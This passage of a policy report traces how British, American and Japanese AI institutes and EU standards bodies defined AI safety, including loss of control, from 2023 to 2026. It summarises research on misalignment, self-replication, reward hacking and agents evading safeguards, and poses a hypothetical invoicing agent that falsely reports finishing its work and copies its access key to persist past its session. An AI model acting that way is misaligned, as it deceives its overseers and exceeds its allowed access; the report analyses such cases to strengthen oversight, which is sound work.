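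In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same evaluations on Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. They measured general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether the model added unsupported claims when answering from a supplied text. The test was largely about method, because a government can't rely on either score if two institutes test the same model and get different results. The teams found that small differences in procedure could change the results. A second exercise, which Singapore led, examined whether models' safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English.

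In July 2025 the network reported on a third exercise, with AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. According to UK AISI, it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise touched on both security and ordinary reliability, since an agent that reveals a customer's address may have been tricked by an attacker or may have made a mistake. Loss of control was not among its named subjects.

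The exercises were mostly rehearsals, which work best with a test that every member can run, so they don't show that the members had rejected loss of control as a concern. Members also did more demanding work in pairs. The British and American institutes, partners since April 2024, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

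### Britain drops the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee and a written statement to Parliament. The two documents overlap heavily but differ on whether anything had changed.

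Kyle (2025) wrote in the letter that the institute would from then on not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which implies a decision to exclude them. In the statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the team's work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

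The founding paper contradicts the second version, at least on bias, because it lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the planned tests. The government's launch announcement also mentioned bias before any other risk. Kyle's claim is more accurate as a description of what the staff had mostly done since then. Freedom of speech was not among the four test areas, so he was excluding something the institute had not taken on.

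Both documents place chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse in scope, as examples of serious risks with security implications. Both also announce a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. This is security in the broad sense, which includes protecting the public from misuse.

Both also end with a passage that much of the early commentary missed. Kyle cited the 2025 edition of the safety report that Yoshua Bengio leads, and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government must not ignore them. He did not use the words "loss of control" or "misalignment", and a reader who knew only the new name could easily have assumed that both concerns had been dropped.

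On the day the British institute's new name was announced, Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok. Meyer put the change in the context of that week's Paris AI summit, where Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration and Vice President JD Vance had told delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The timing makes American influence plausible, but it doesn't show that British ministers copied the American renaming, which came nearly four months later.

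### The argument over bias

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected at once. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, complained in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that attention to bias had been "explicitly cut out of the new AISI's scope". He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. His main complaint was that the government had promised to deal with these harms through AISI, and it was unclear whether anyone else now would. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the move another downgrade of ethical considerations.

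The first official answers did not address this. The Independent reported that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that its focus had been on security from the start. Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias from now on and had received no reply by publication. Meyer also noted that the institute had invited grant applications on social harms of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's account.

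Kyle's letter was more specific. He said the department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which covers ways of checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. This division of labour is reasonable on paper, because bias often depends on where people use a system. A recruitment tool and a benefits calculator can treat people unfairly in different ways, and officials who know those fields may be better placed to notice than a team that tests frontier models.

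Kyle's reply only partly answered Birtwistle's question about a plan, and it came after the decision. The institute had planned to test the most advanced models for bias itself, and Kyle named no other team that would do so. A challenge fund can pay for a tool without anyone using it on the latest chatbot.

The objection predates the new name. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported that some analysts criticised the first institutes for specialising too narrowly and potentially neglecting fairness and bias. The renaming then excluded those subjects from the remit.

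### Loss of control after the renaming

Less than a month after the announcement, UK AISI outlined its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. A paper on managing the risks of misaligned agents followed in April, along with RepliBench, a set of tests of AI systems' ability to replicate themselves. On 6 May 2025 the institute published its full research agenda, which set out its priorities, the risks behind them and its approach to solutions. Its later work continued to cover loss of control and alignment.

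The institute has a Control team and a Red Team. The Red Team published an investigation of misalignment in several Claude models in November 2025 and reported in April 2026 on whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research. The following month, a Model Transparency team examined whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. The institute and its partners also pay outside researchers to work on alignment through the Alignment Project. In July 2026 a cyber test at the institute went wrong and AI agents acted against real people and organisations, which gave the staff an incident to investigate.

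For misalignment, the record since 2025 goes against the Center for AI Policy's charge that the institute would neglect unintended harms. Meyer's early impression was also wrong. The British renaming removed bias from the institute's scope but kept the control of AI systems, so "security" in the British title now includes problems that have no attacker, unlike the usual meaning of the word in network security.

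Kyle mentioned misinformation in neither document, but the institute continued to work on it in a different form. In September 2025 its Human Influence team published a large study of whether people who use chatbots for political information end up better informed or misinformed. In December it published another on how AI persuades people. RealityTest, which followed in 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. This is close to content authenticity, but it applies to conversations and does not help with a photograph that has lost its record. The institute also began a partnership with the voice-generation company ElevenLabs on the security and social implications of synthetic voices.

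The founding area of "societal impacts" did not disappear entirely. Persuasion and false information can count as security problems because a hostile state might exploit them. A model that marks down job applicants with foreign names is harder to classify that way, even though this harm may be more common.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The centre stayed inside NIST, which described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

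In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the US institute's core mission under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, published by Harvard's Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) instead considered the change a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

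A comparison with Kelly's plan of June 2024 supports MacKenzie on testing, since CAISI kept the evaluation of models for national security risks and the voluntary agreements with developers. The new task list, reproduced by SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy, also keeps guidelines on the security of AI systems and help with voluntary standards.

The rest of the comparison supports Carvao's view. The new list omits basic research on interpretability and guidance on detecting synthetic content. CAISI would instead evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and represent American interests against what the government considers burdensome foreign regulation. By March 2026, NIST (2026) summarised the centre's focus in five areas. Only two concern safety or security in any usual sense: supporting secure deployment and protecting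 American AI from adversaries. The other three are spreading the use of AI in the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, and tracking competition with China.

The most important phrase for loss of control is "demonstrable risks". As quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick introduced cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons with "such as", which leaves room for other risks. But Bengio and colleagues knew of only partial examples of loss of control, all from laboratories, so an official who wanted to exclude the subject could have done so on the wording alone. Waiting until the risk is fully demonstrated would also mean acting too late.

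The American and British renamings are often mentioned together, but they cut different things. The clearer American cut was synthetic content, which was in the institute's 2024 plan but not in CAISI's 2025 task list. Loss of control is a less clear case, because Kelly's published plan had not included it by name. In Britain in 2025, a minister dropped one of the institute's best-documented concerns while keeping its most speculative one.

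CAISI then changed its name again. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follows the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". Superintelligence usually means a system that surpasses human abilities, the kind people most often have in mind when they worry about losing control, but the task list still does not mention loss of control.

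The centre's staff have done work closer to the subject than their instructions require. They published a blog post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a behaviour that fits the definition of reward hacking. They have also issued practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability AI gives a person attempting a task.

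The centre's public documents may be an increasingly poor guide to the rest of its work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released a voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. Two months later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). While the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly it covers loss of control, if at all.

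Congress might change the remit again. A June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, with "security" replacing "standards" in the name.

In May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium. It now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, and has six task groups in place of the original five. Five of the groups cover draft standards for testing, tools for assessing risks, evaluation methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security, the last of which restarts earlier work. The sixth works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack in the language models that intelligence analysts use. No group covers synthetic content any more, and there is still no group on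 loss of control.

### The network without "safety"

By late 2025 the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" no longer described two of the network's most prominent members, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' work without specifying which harms it is meant to address. That probably made it easier to keep governments in the network when they no longer agreed on the purpose of that work.

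The network's work since then has been similar. In February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India, it published a paper on areas of consensus and open questions in AI evaluation. According to UK AISI, members met in Seoul that summer and continued to work on best practice and unsolved problems in measurement. Agreement on method is useful for every risk, including loss of control, because tests for deception and tests for chemical knowledge both need sound statistics, but it doesn't commit any member to run either kind of test.

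### Where each concern stands

The grades below follow the five-step scale and are based on each body's published plans and work. A grade of "absent" refers only to this published material, so the body may still have done private work.

| Body and date | Security | Content authenticity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, founding paper of 2023 | Given a definition or test | Named | Given a definition or test |
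| UK AISI, 2026 | Funded | Given a definition or test | Funded |
| US institute, 2024 | Funded | Funded | Absent |
| CAISSI, 2026 | Funded | Absent | Absent |
| US consortium, 2024 | Assigned | Assigned | Absent |
| US consortium, 2026 | Assigned | Absent | Absent |
| International network, 2024 to 2026 | Given a definition or test | Funded | Absent |

UK AISI's grade for authenticity is based on RealityTest and would be lower if the category covered only images and recordings. The network's grade for the same concern is based on the pledges of 2024 and does not cover whether members kept up the work after the name changed. The network's "absent" grade for loss of control applies only to its joint tests and founding priorities. Individual members, especially Britain, work on the subject under their own names.

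CAISI's grade for loss of control is the least certain in the table. Its blog post on cheating agents at least touches on misalignment, but cheating falls short of escaping human control. A single line about loss of control in the task list would be enough to change the grade to "named".

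## 2024 to 2026: Japan's AI Safety Institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), established in February 2024, traces its founding to the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint G7 effort on rules for advanced AI. G7 leaders agreed to start the process in May 2023, the year Japan chaired the group. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, they issued eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

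### From the Hiroshima code to the Activity Map

The code's first action is for developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Its list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, dangers to health and safety, bias, disinformation, and events that could set off a chain reaction across a whole city or community. It also covers models that copy themselves or train other models. Self-replication is closely related to loss of control, because switching off one copy achieves little if others are running elsewhere. The G7 set no test for self-replication, so it rates "named" on the five-step scale.

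The seventh action deals only with content authentication. Developers should use watermarks or other techniques that let people recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible.

In February 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute published the "Activity Map on AI Safety" (*AMAIS*), a chart of everything it thought AI safety required. Staff took its fifteen headings from the Hiroshima documents and the declarations of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. One heading is "Content Authentication & Provenance", and its listed vocabulary includes watermarking, AI labels and the Originator Profile. Loss of control has no heading, and self-replication appears in neither the headings nor the vocabulary. "Alignment" is one of six terms under evaluation and red-teaming, and "AI-agent" is one of eleven under societal risks.

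J-AISI mostly turned principles and actions into the map's headings, so a concern with its own action got a heading and a concern inside a list did not. Fake images could therefore get a heading, and self-copying systems none, without anyone deciding that the images mattered more. J-AISI also called the map a discussion paper and stated that it did not prescribe any institute's work. The map is therefore good evidence of what Japanese officials were considering in early 2025, but an omission from it does little to show that they chose to neglect a topic.

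The same paper's page on terminology gives "AI agent" as an example of a term that people leave vague or undefined. J-AISI settled on its own definition seventeen months later.

### A definition from guidelines for business

J-AISI took its definition of AI safety from the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first issued in April 2024 for companies that develop, provide or use AI. Seven of the guidelines' ten principles call for cooperation between companies along the whole supply chain. J-AISI kept six of these and dropped accountability, reasoning that a company achieves accountability by checking its measures on the other six and making clear who is responsible for what.

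Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.10)* (2025) explains the six elements roughly as follows:

- **Human-centricity.** AI does not violate constitutional or internationally recognised human rights, and it helps people pursue their own well-being.
- **Safety.** AI does not damage anyone's life, body, property or mind, or the environment.
- **Fairness.** Companies try to remove unjust bias, and judge whether the bias they cannot remove is acceptable.
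- **Privacy.** Companies protect personal information according to its importance and obey the law.
- **Security.** Unauthorised manipulation does not change or stop the AI's behaviour.
- **Transparency.** Companies keep the system verifiable and give people reasonable information about it.

"Safety" is thus one of the six elements of "AI safety". This is less confusing in Japanese, because the institute uses the English loanword *sēfuti* for the whole concept and an ordinary Japanese word, *anzensei*, for the element. In the full report of a task force on testing tools, Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) calls AI safety a comprehensive concept that includes both security and safety in their conventional senses.

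The definition is broad, but it began as a list of good business conduct, and none of its six elements is about keeping a system under human control. A misaligned system that destroyed a customer's files would fail the safety element, but a badly written backup program that did the same would fail it too. The security element protects an AI system from people who have no right to stop it. That protection is reasonable, but a system that ignored every stop command, including its owner's, would also satisfy the wording.

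J-AISI could propose a change, since it and the economy ministry run the study group that updates the business guidelines. The ministries released version 1.2 of the guidelines in March 2026, and the security element still reads the same way.

### The evaluation guide of March 2025

The evaluation guide turns the six elements into questions that a company can ask about its own product. J-AISI published it in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025, mainly to cover models that handle images. J-AISI wrote it for the managers who build or supply AI systems and the executives responsible for those systems. It expects companies to do most of the testing themselves, though it recommends including people from outside the project or the firm. The British institute, by contrast, tests frontier models with its own staff.

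The guide has ten "perspectives":

1. control of toxic output
2. prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
3. fairness and inclusion
4. high-risk and unintended use
5. privacy
6. security
7. explainability
8. robustness
9. data quality
10. verifiability

Each comes with example risks and test questions. For robustness, for instance, a tester enters the same data several times and checks that the answers agree.

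This edition already included tests for content authenticity. If a product attaches authentication data to its output, testers should check that it still does so across different prompts. They should also ask whether readers can recognise its output as machine-made in a news article or on social media.

The guide uses almost none of the vocabulary of misalignment and loss of control. "Autonomy" appears in the definition of an AI system and in a passing remark about agents, while "autonomous" describes decisions by human users. "Control" mostly concerns harmful output and personal information. The guide mentions shutdown as damage that an attack or a configuration mistake might cause. The verb "deceive" appears only in a note on optical illusions, which might confuse a model that reads images. The closest test is whether a system steers users into choices that are bad for them, which could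 also apply to a sales chatbot. None of the questions cover whether the system pursues its own goals, lies about its work or stops when its owner tells it to.

Two limits on the guide's scope help explain this. It dealt with systems built around large language models, at a time when many such systems only answered questions. It also dealt mainly with direct effects on end users, such as suffering discrimination or reading something offensive. J-AISI called wider effects on society a "socio-technical problem" and left them for further study because experts in Japan and abroad had not agreed how to evaluate them.

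### What changed in July 2026

J-AISI revised the guide again on 7 July 2026 because companies had begun to use AI agents that act without asking permission. The new edition, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第 1.20 版）* (2026), changes how the guide treats loss of control.

Staff at Japan's AI Safety Institute collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents, according to *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), the official summary of the institute's guide to evaluating AI safety. They sorted the risks by the component where a problem starts and by the harm it does. They also consulted Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report. They then added questions about agents to several existing evaluation perspectives and wrote a new section, "observation and control". The summary lists the section's two parts, autonomous behaviour and interaction with outside systems, as separate perspectives.

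Observation means monitoring an agent continuously, and control means having a way to stop or correct it. For autonomous behaviour, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests checks of three kinds:

- **Prevention.** The agent has only the access rights it needs and cannot perform file operations that nobody has authorised.
- **Observation.** The company can detect tampering with the agent's memory, see which components it called, and notice high-risk actions such as deleting files or raising its own privileges. It can also notice when the agent drifts from its original goal or the user's intention over a long run.
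- **Control.** A person can step in and stop the agent when monitoring shows something abnormal during a high-risk task, or shows that the agent has drifted.

Since July 2026, J-AISI's guide has included a check of whether authorised people can stop an AI system. Similar questions now appear under unintended use, privacy and security. In the procedure J-AISI describes, testers first compare the design documents and access settings with a checklist. They then run the agent in conditions close to real use, feed it test data and simulated attacks, and confirm that the stop function works.

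The institute also widened the scope to include direct effects on the networks, databases and outside services that a system can reach. For agents, the scope includes indirect effects where appropriate.

An appendix covers much of the subject missing in 2025. J-AISI defines misalignment much as Bengio and colleagues do, and traces it to mistakes in setting an agent's goal or to skewed training data. It defines "self-proliferation" as agents copying or creating themselves until nobody can control their number, and one of the new checks is a count of running agents. J-AISI warns that an agent might get round its safeguards, take over privileges, or pretend to be obedient to avoid a safety mechanism. It also warns that an agent's own reasoning could lead it to sabotage others, even without an attacker.

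J-AISI's classification is sometimes odd. It puts misalignment and deliberately false answers under explainability, which is about letting users see the grounds for an output. Seeing the grounds helps people discover a wrong goal but doesn't correct it. J-AISI also links autonomous behaviour to human-centricity, security and transparency, but not to the safety element. Still, the institute was able to add the whole subject of control without rewriting any of the six elements.

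Several of the dangers in the appendix have no matching test. None of the questions covers agents that try to avoid being stopped. The nearest check, for machinery, is that the agent cannot bypass the equipment's safety measures. There is also no separate test for deliberately false answers. J-AISI recommends that companies retrieve an agent's "chain of thought", the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and check it for signs of drift. This text is useful evidence only as far as it matches what the agent is doing. J-AISI notes a dispute over whether companies should store it at all, and suggests encrypting it and opening it after an incident.

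### An office agent hides a failure

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to issue forty invoices overnight, and no attacker interferes with it. The agent reads the orders and starts creating invoices in the accounting system and emailing them to customers, but the system rejects twelve because the orders lack tax numbers. In the morning, the agent reports that it has issued all forty. It has also copied its access key for the accounting system into a shared folder so that it could carry on if its session expired.

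The table shows which of the guide's questions would expose the false report or the copied key.

| Perspective | March 2025 edition | Questions added in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Neither | Neither |
| Misinformation and manipulation | The false report, if a tester compares it with the accounting records | None added |
| Fairness and inclusion | Neither | Neither |
| High-risk and unintended use | Perhaps the false report, as output that could cost the user money | The copied key, as an action outside the agent's role |
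| Privacy | Neither, since the key isn't personal data | Neither |
| Security | The copied key, only if a test for leaks happens to cover it | The copied key, through checks on access to confidential information |
| Explainability | The false report, if the displayed reasoning mentions the rejections | The false report, if monitoring notices that the rejections went missing between steps |
| Robustness | Neither | None added |
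| Data quality | At best the missing tax numbers | None added |
| Verifiability | Neither during the test, though a good log would show both afterwards | None added |
| Observation and control | Not in this edition | The copied key, as a high-risk file operation |

A careful tester using the 2025 edition could have found both problems, but would have needed some luck. Its questions suited a chatbot whose answers can be right or wrong, but the worst thing this agent did was not an answer to a question. The edition's main scope also excluded the customers who never got their invoices, because they weren't the agent's users.

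The 2026 questions check for the copied key in several ways, so one weak check matters less, but they still depend on the company's settings. An agent that issues invoices writes files all night, so a company that treats every file operation as high-risk will send its supervisors more alerts than they can review. J-AISI lists this saturation of people's capacity to monitor among the harms to expect.

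The false report could still go undetected. The guide calls for logs and for checks on whether information goes missing between steps, but it never recommends comparing an agent's account of its work with the log. A tester could do this easily by setting up a dummy accounting system that rejects twelve invoices and checking whether the agent reports the rejections.

### Working groups, companies and effects on society

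Much of J-AISI's other work also targets particular industries. In March 2025 it set up a working group to try out safety evaluation in business, with four subgroups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard). More than thirty organisations took part in the first year, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Each subgroup chose real uses of AI and tested evaluations on them.

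Two subgroups have since produced their own guides. The Japan Research Institute (2026), a Tokyo think tank, presented the healthcare guide in a talk in June 2026. The robotics subgroup published its guide, Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), on 23 July. The robotics subgroup has the most reason to work on stopping a machine, since a robot that misses a stop command can injure somebody. No subgroup is responsible for general-purpose models or for systems that pursue unintended goals.

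The conformity subgroup and the institute's standards staff connect this work with SC 42, the international standards committee. Staff have served as secretaries for SC 42 and two of its working groups. They have also helped study joint certification for AI, with a focus on human-machine teaming. Japan therefore has a way to turn its questions for companies into international requirements, if other countries agree.

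In September 2025 the institute also released a free software tool for running evaluations based on its guide, with test data and source code. A task force of companies began advising on improvements that October, and Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists Fujitsu, NEC, NTT, Microsoft and Preferred Networks among the members. A separate project, begun the same month, brings organisations together to build Japanese safety benchmarks. Companies directly influence what the tool measures, which makes them more likely to use it, but they have less reason to ask for a test that might delay a product.

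J-AISI's most deliberate attempt to look beyond end users was an October 2025 report on the specific threats that AI systems pose to society. The institute describes the report as basic material for evaluations that start from a system's effects. The July 2026 guide includes some of this thinking. It warns that agents could take over people's jobs, weaken their skills and leave them isolated, but it has few tests for such effects. No single company can measure how agents affect employment, although it can check whether its own agent tells users that it is an AI.

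On 29 October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. The annual report's only paragraph on the memorandum describes its purpose as a trusted AI ecosystem and mentions no model tests. Elsewhere in the report, J-AISI notes that the British and American institutes evaluate models with private companies and writes that Japan "needs to explore cooperation" of this kind. J-AISI wrote this five months after the signing, so the memorandum had probably not yet led to anything like the British and American pre-release tests.

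### The case for a flexible scope

J-AISI has a reason to keep its scope flexible, since a fixed one would soon be out of date. According to its annual report, products change every month or quarter and every country organises the work differently, so the staff are "thinking as we run". The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, told a benchmark project in May 2026 that J-AISI sets its scope flexibly within five areas: effects on society, governance, AI systems, content and data (Murakami, 2026, *AISIの活動紹介*). She said its purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its tasks include deterring AI-related events that threaten lives, property or national security.

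The task force on the evaluation tool made the commercial argument in Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026). It wanted to avoid both unsafe AI that companies develop and use without restraint and safe AI that nobody wants because testing has made it expensive and less useful. The second worry is reasonable for voluntary guidance, since companies can ignore a checklist they find too burdensome.

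J-AISI doesn't claim to be complete, either. Both editions of the guide state that the perspectives are not exhaustive and will change.

The record supports the claim of flexibility. J-AISI published three editions of the guide in less than two years, while SC 42 took more than two and a half years to produce its document on controllability alone. The third edition also filled the largest gap in the second. Companies that will never send a model to a government laboratory can still use the guide. For example, an insurer that builds a claims agent on somebody else's model can apply the checks on access rights and stop functions straight away.

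J-AISI's weakness was that it added tests for control only after agents had spread, and it gave their spread as the reason. The British government had planned tests for deception and resistance to human intervention in November 2023. J-AISI had read that plan, since its guide cites the British founding paper for the kinds of risk it covers. Waiting for a technology to spread before adding tests is sensible when early failures are small and easy to reverse, as with twelve missing invoices, but it works badly when a company cannot undo the failure.

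J-AISI calls itself a virtual organisation, spread across bodies with different rules on handling information. It reports that several layers of governance make it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly" and that civil service pay makes it hard to recruit. It had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, and the government has promised to expand it.

### J-AISI on the five-step scale

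Security is the only risk with its own team at the institute. In March 2026 the institute had six teams: strategy and planning, framework, technology, security, standards, and utilisation. By July it had three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. J-AISI has published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, a guide to red-teaming and a framework for responding to incidents. It has also held four meetings with experts on what "AI security" should mean, because it found no consistent definition. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the cabinet revised its AI policy guidelines a week after the new guide appeared, to strengthen defences against cyberattacks. The emphasis on security is therefore likely to grow.

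J-AISI also plans to evaluate the "abuse" of frontier models, which ordinarily means misuse by people, and to give technical support to official investigations of deepfakes. Neither plan changes a grade yet. Misalignment and loss of control reach the third step because of the July 2026 guide. They go no higher because J-AISI has announced no team or project for either, although paid staff wrote the questions. Deception by an AI system is rated only "named", since the guide describes it but gives testers no way to tell a pass from a failure.

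| Concern | Evaluation guide, March 2025 | J-AISI as a whole, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Given a definition or test | Funded |
| Content authenticity | Given a definition or test | Given a definition or test |
| Bias | Given a definition or test | Given a definition or test |
| Misalignment | Absent | Given a definition or test |
| Loss of control | Absent | Given a definition or test |
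| Deception by an AI system | Absent | Named |

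## 2021 to 2026: European standards and the code of practice

Unlike the voluntary evaluation guide from Japan's national institute, the documents that define AI safety in the European Union support a law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act regulates AI in two ways, so the EU has two official lists of what needs checking.

The older approach is product safety. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that since 1985 the EU has written "essential requirements" for products into law and left the technical details to standards bodies. The AI Act extends this method from goods such as toys and medical devices to "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in education, hiring, courts and critical infrastructure. Inspectors judge these products against their intended purpose. That works for software that ranks job applicants, but a large language model has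 no single purpose. The Act therefore gives providers of general-purpose AI models separate duties, and a code of practice sets out how they can meet them.

### Ten subjects for high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The committee's job is mainly to support EU legislation, but its scope statement, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, also includes considering whether to adopt documents from the international committee SC 42.

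The European Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. Two years later it replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which lists ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment. The standards must help protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but standards committees have little practice with fundamental rights. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked how anyone could translate human rights into technical terms.

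In the request, "risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. In ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, it means risk to the organisation. An expert who sits on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that the international definition would have let firms weigh people's rights against "opportunity and profit". American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 anyway, and the dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission eventually ruled the international standard unsuitable.

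Two passages in the Commission's request make the standards unlikely to address misalignment. The standards should reduce risks that arise from the design of AI systems "in view of their intended purpose". They should also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and which need not include experimental research. Most tests for misaligned behaviour come from experimental research, so JTC 21 could leave them out and still fulfil the request.

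### From a draft to a legal presumption

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs a harmonised standard on logging to know whether its logs satisfy the law. To produce one, a JTC 21 working group writes a draft and sends it to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the text.

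A published harmonised standard gains legal effect only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation creates the presumption of conformity. National governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

The standards need precise wording because companies do their own conformity assessments for most high-risk systems, and a vague standard would let them decide what counts as compliance. The Commission uses a checklist to assess whether the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. When about a dozen officials applied it to all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope.

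Only one of the main standards is finished:

| Subject | Document | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, in force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft of May 2026, sent to enquiry |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |

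The finished standard, EN 18286, covers how a provider organises its work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), so like ISO/IEC 42001 it does not rate any AI system. The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is the document most likely to specify which dangers a provider must consider. The committee has published 18 documents and is working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The published documents include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates for the finished standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* give the other dates.

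CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays in September 2024. The request of June 2025 gave them until 31 August, about ten weeks, and they missed that date too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency measure they adopted in October. If the national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and leave all comments for the next version. This saves months, but a flaw that a charity spots during the enquiry may become part of a harmonised standard before it is corrected.

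EU legislators then postponed key duties for high-risk systems by up to two years, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and governments agreed on 29 June, as the Council of the EU (2026) records. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason the compliance burden was heavier than expected. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the planned publication of the logging standard, so the Commission will probably have to extend it.

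### ETSI's security standard

The EU recognises a third standards body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), but the Commission did not address its request to ETSI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, officials thought that American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The Commission did tell CEN and CENELEC in the request to take ETSI's work into account, particularly on cybersecurity.

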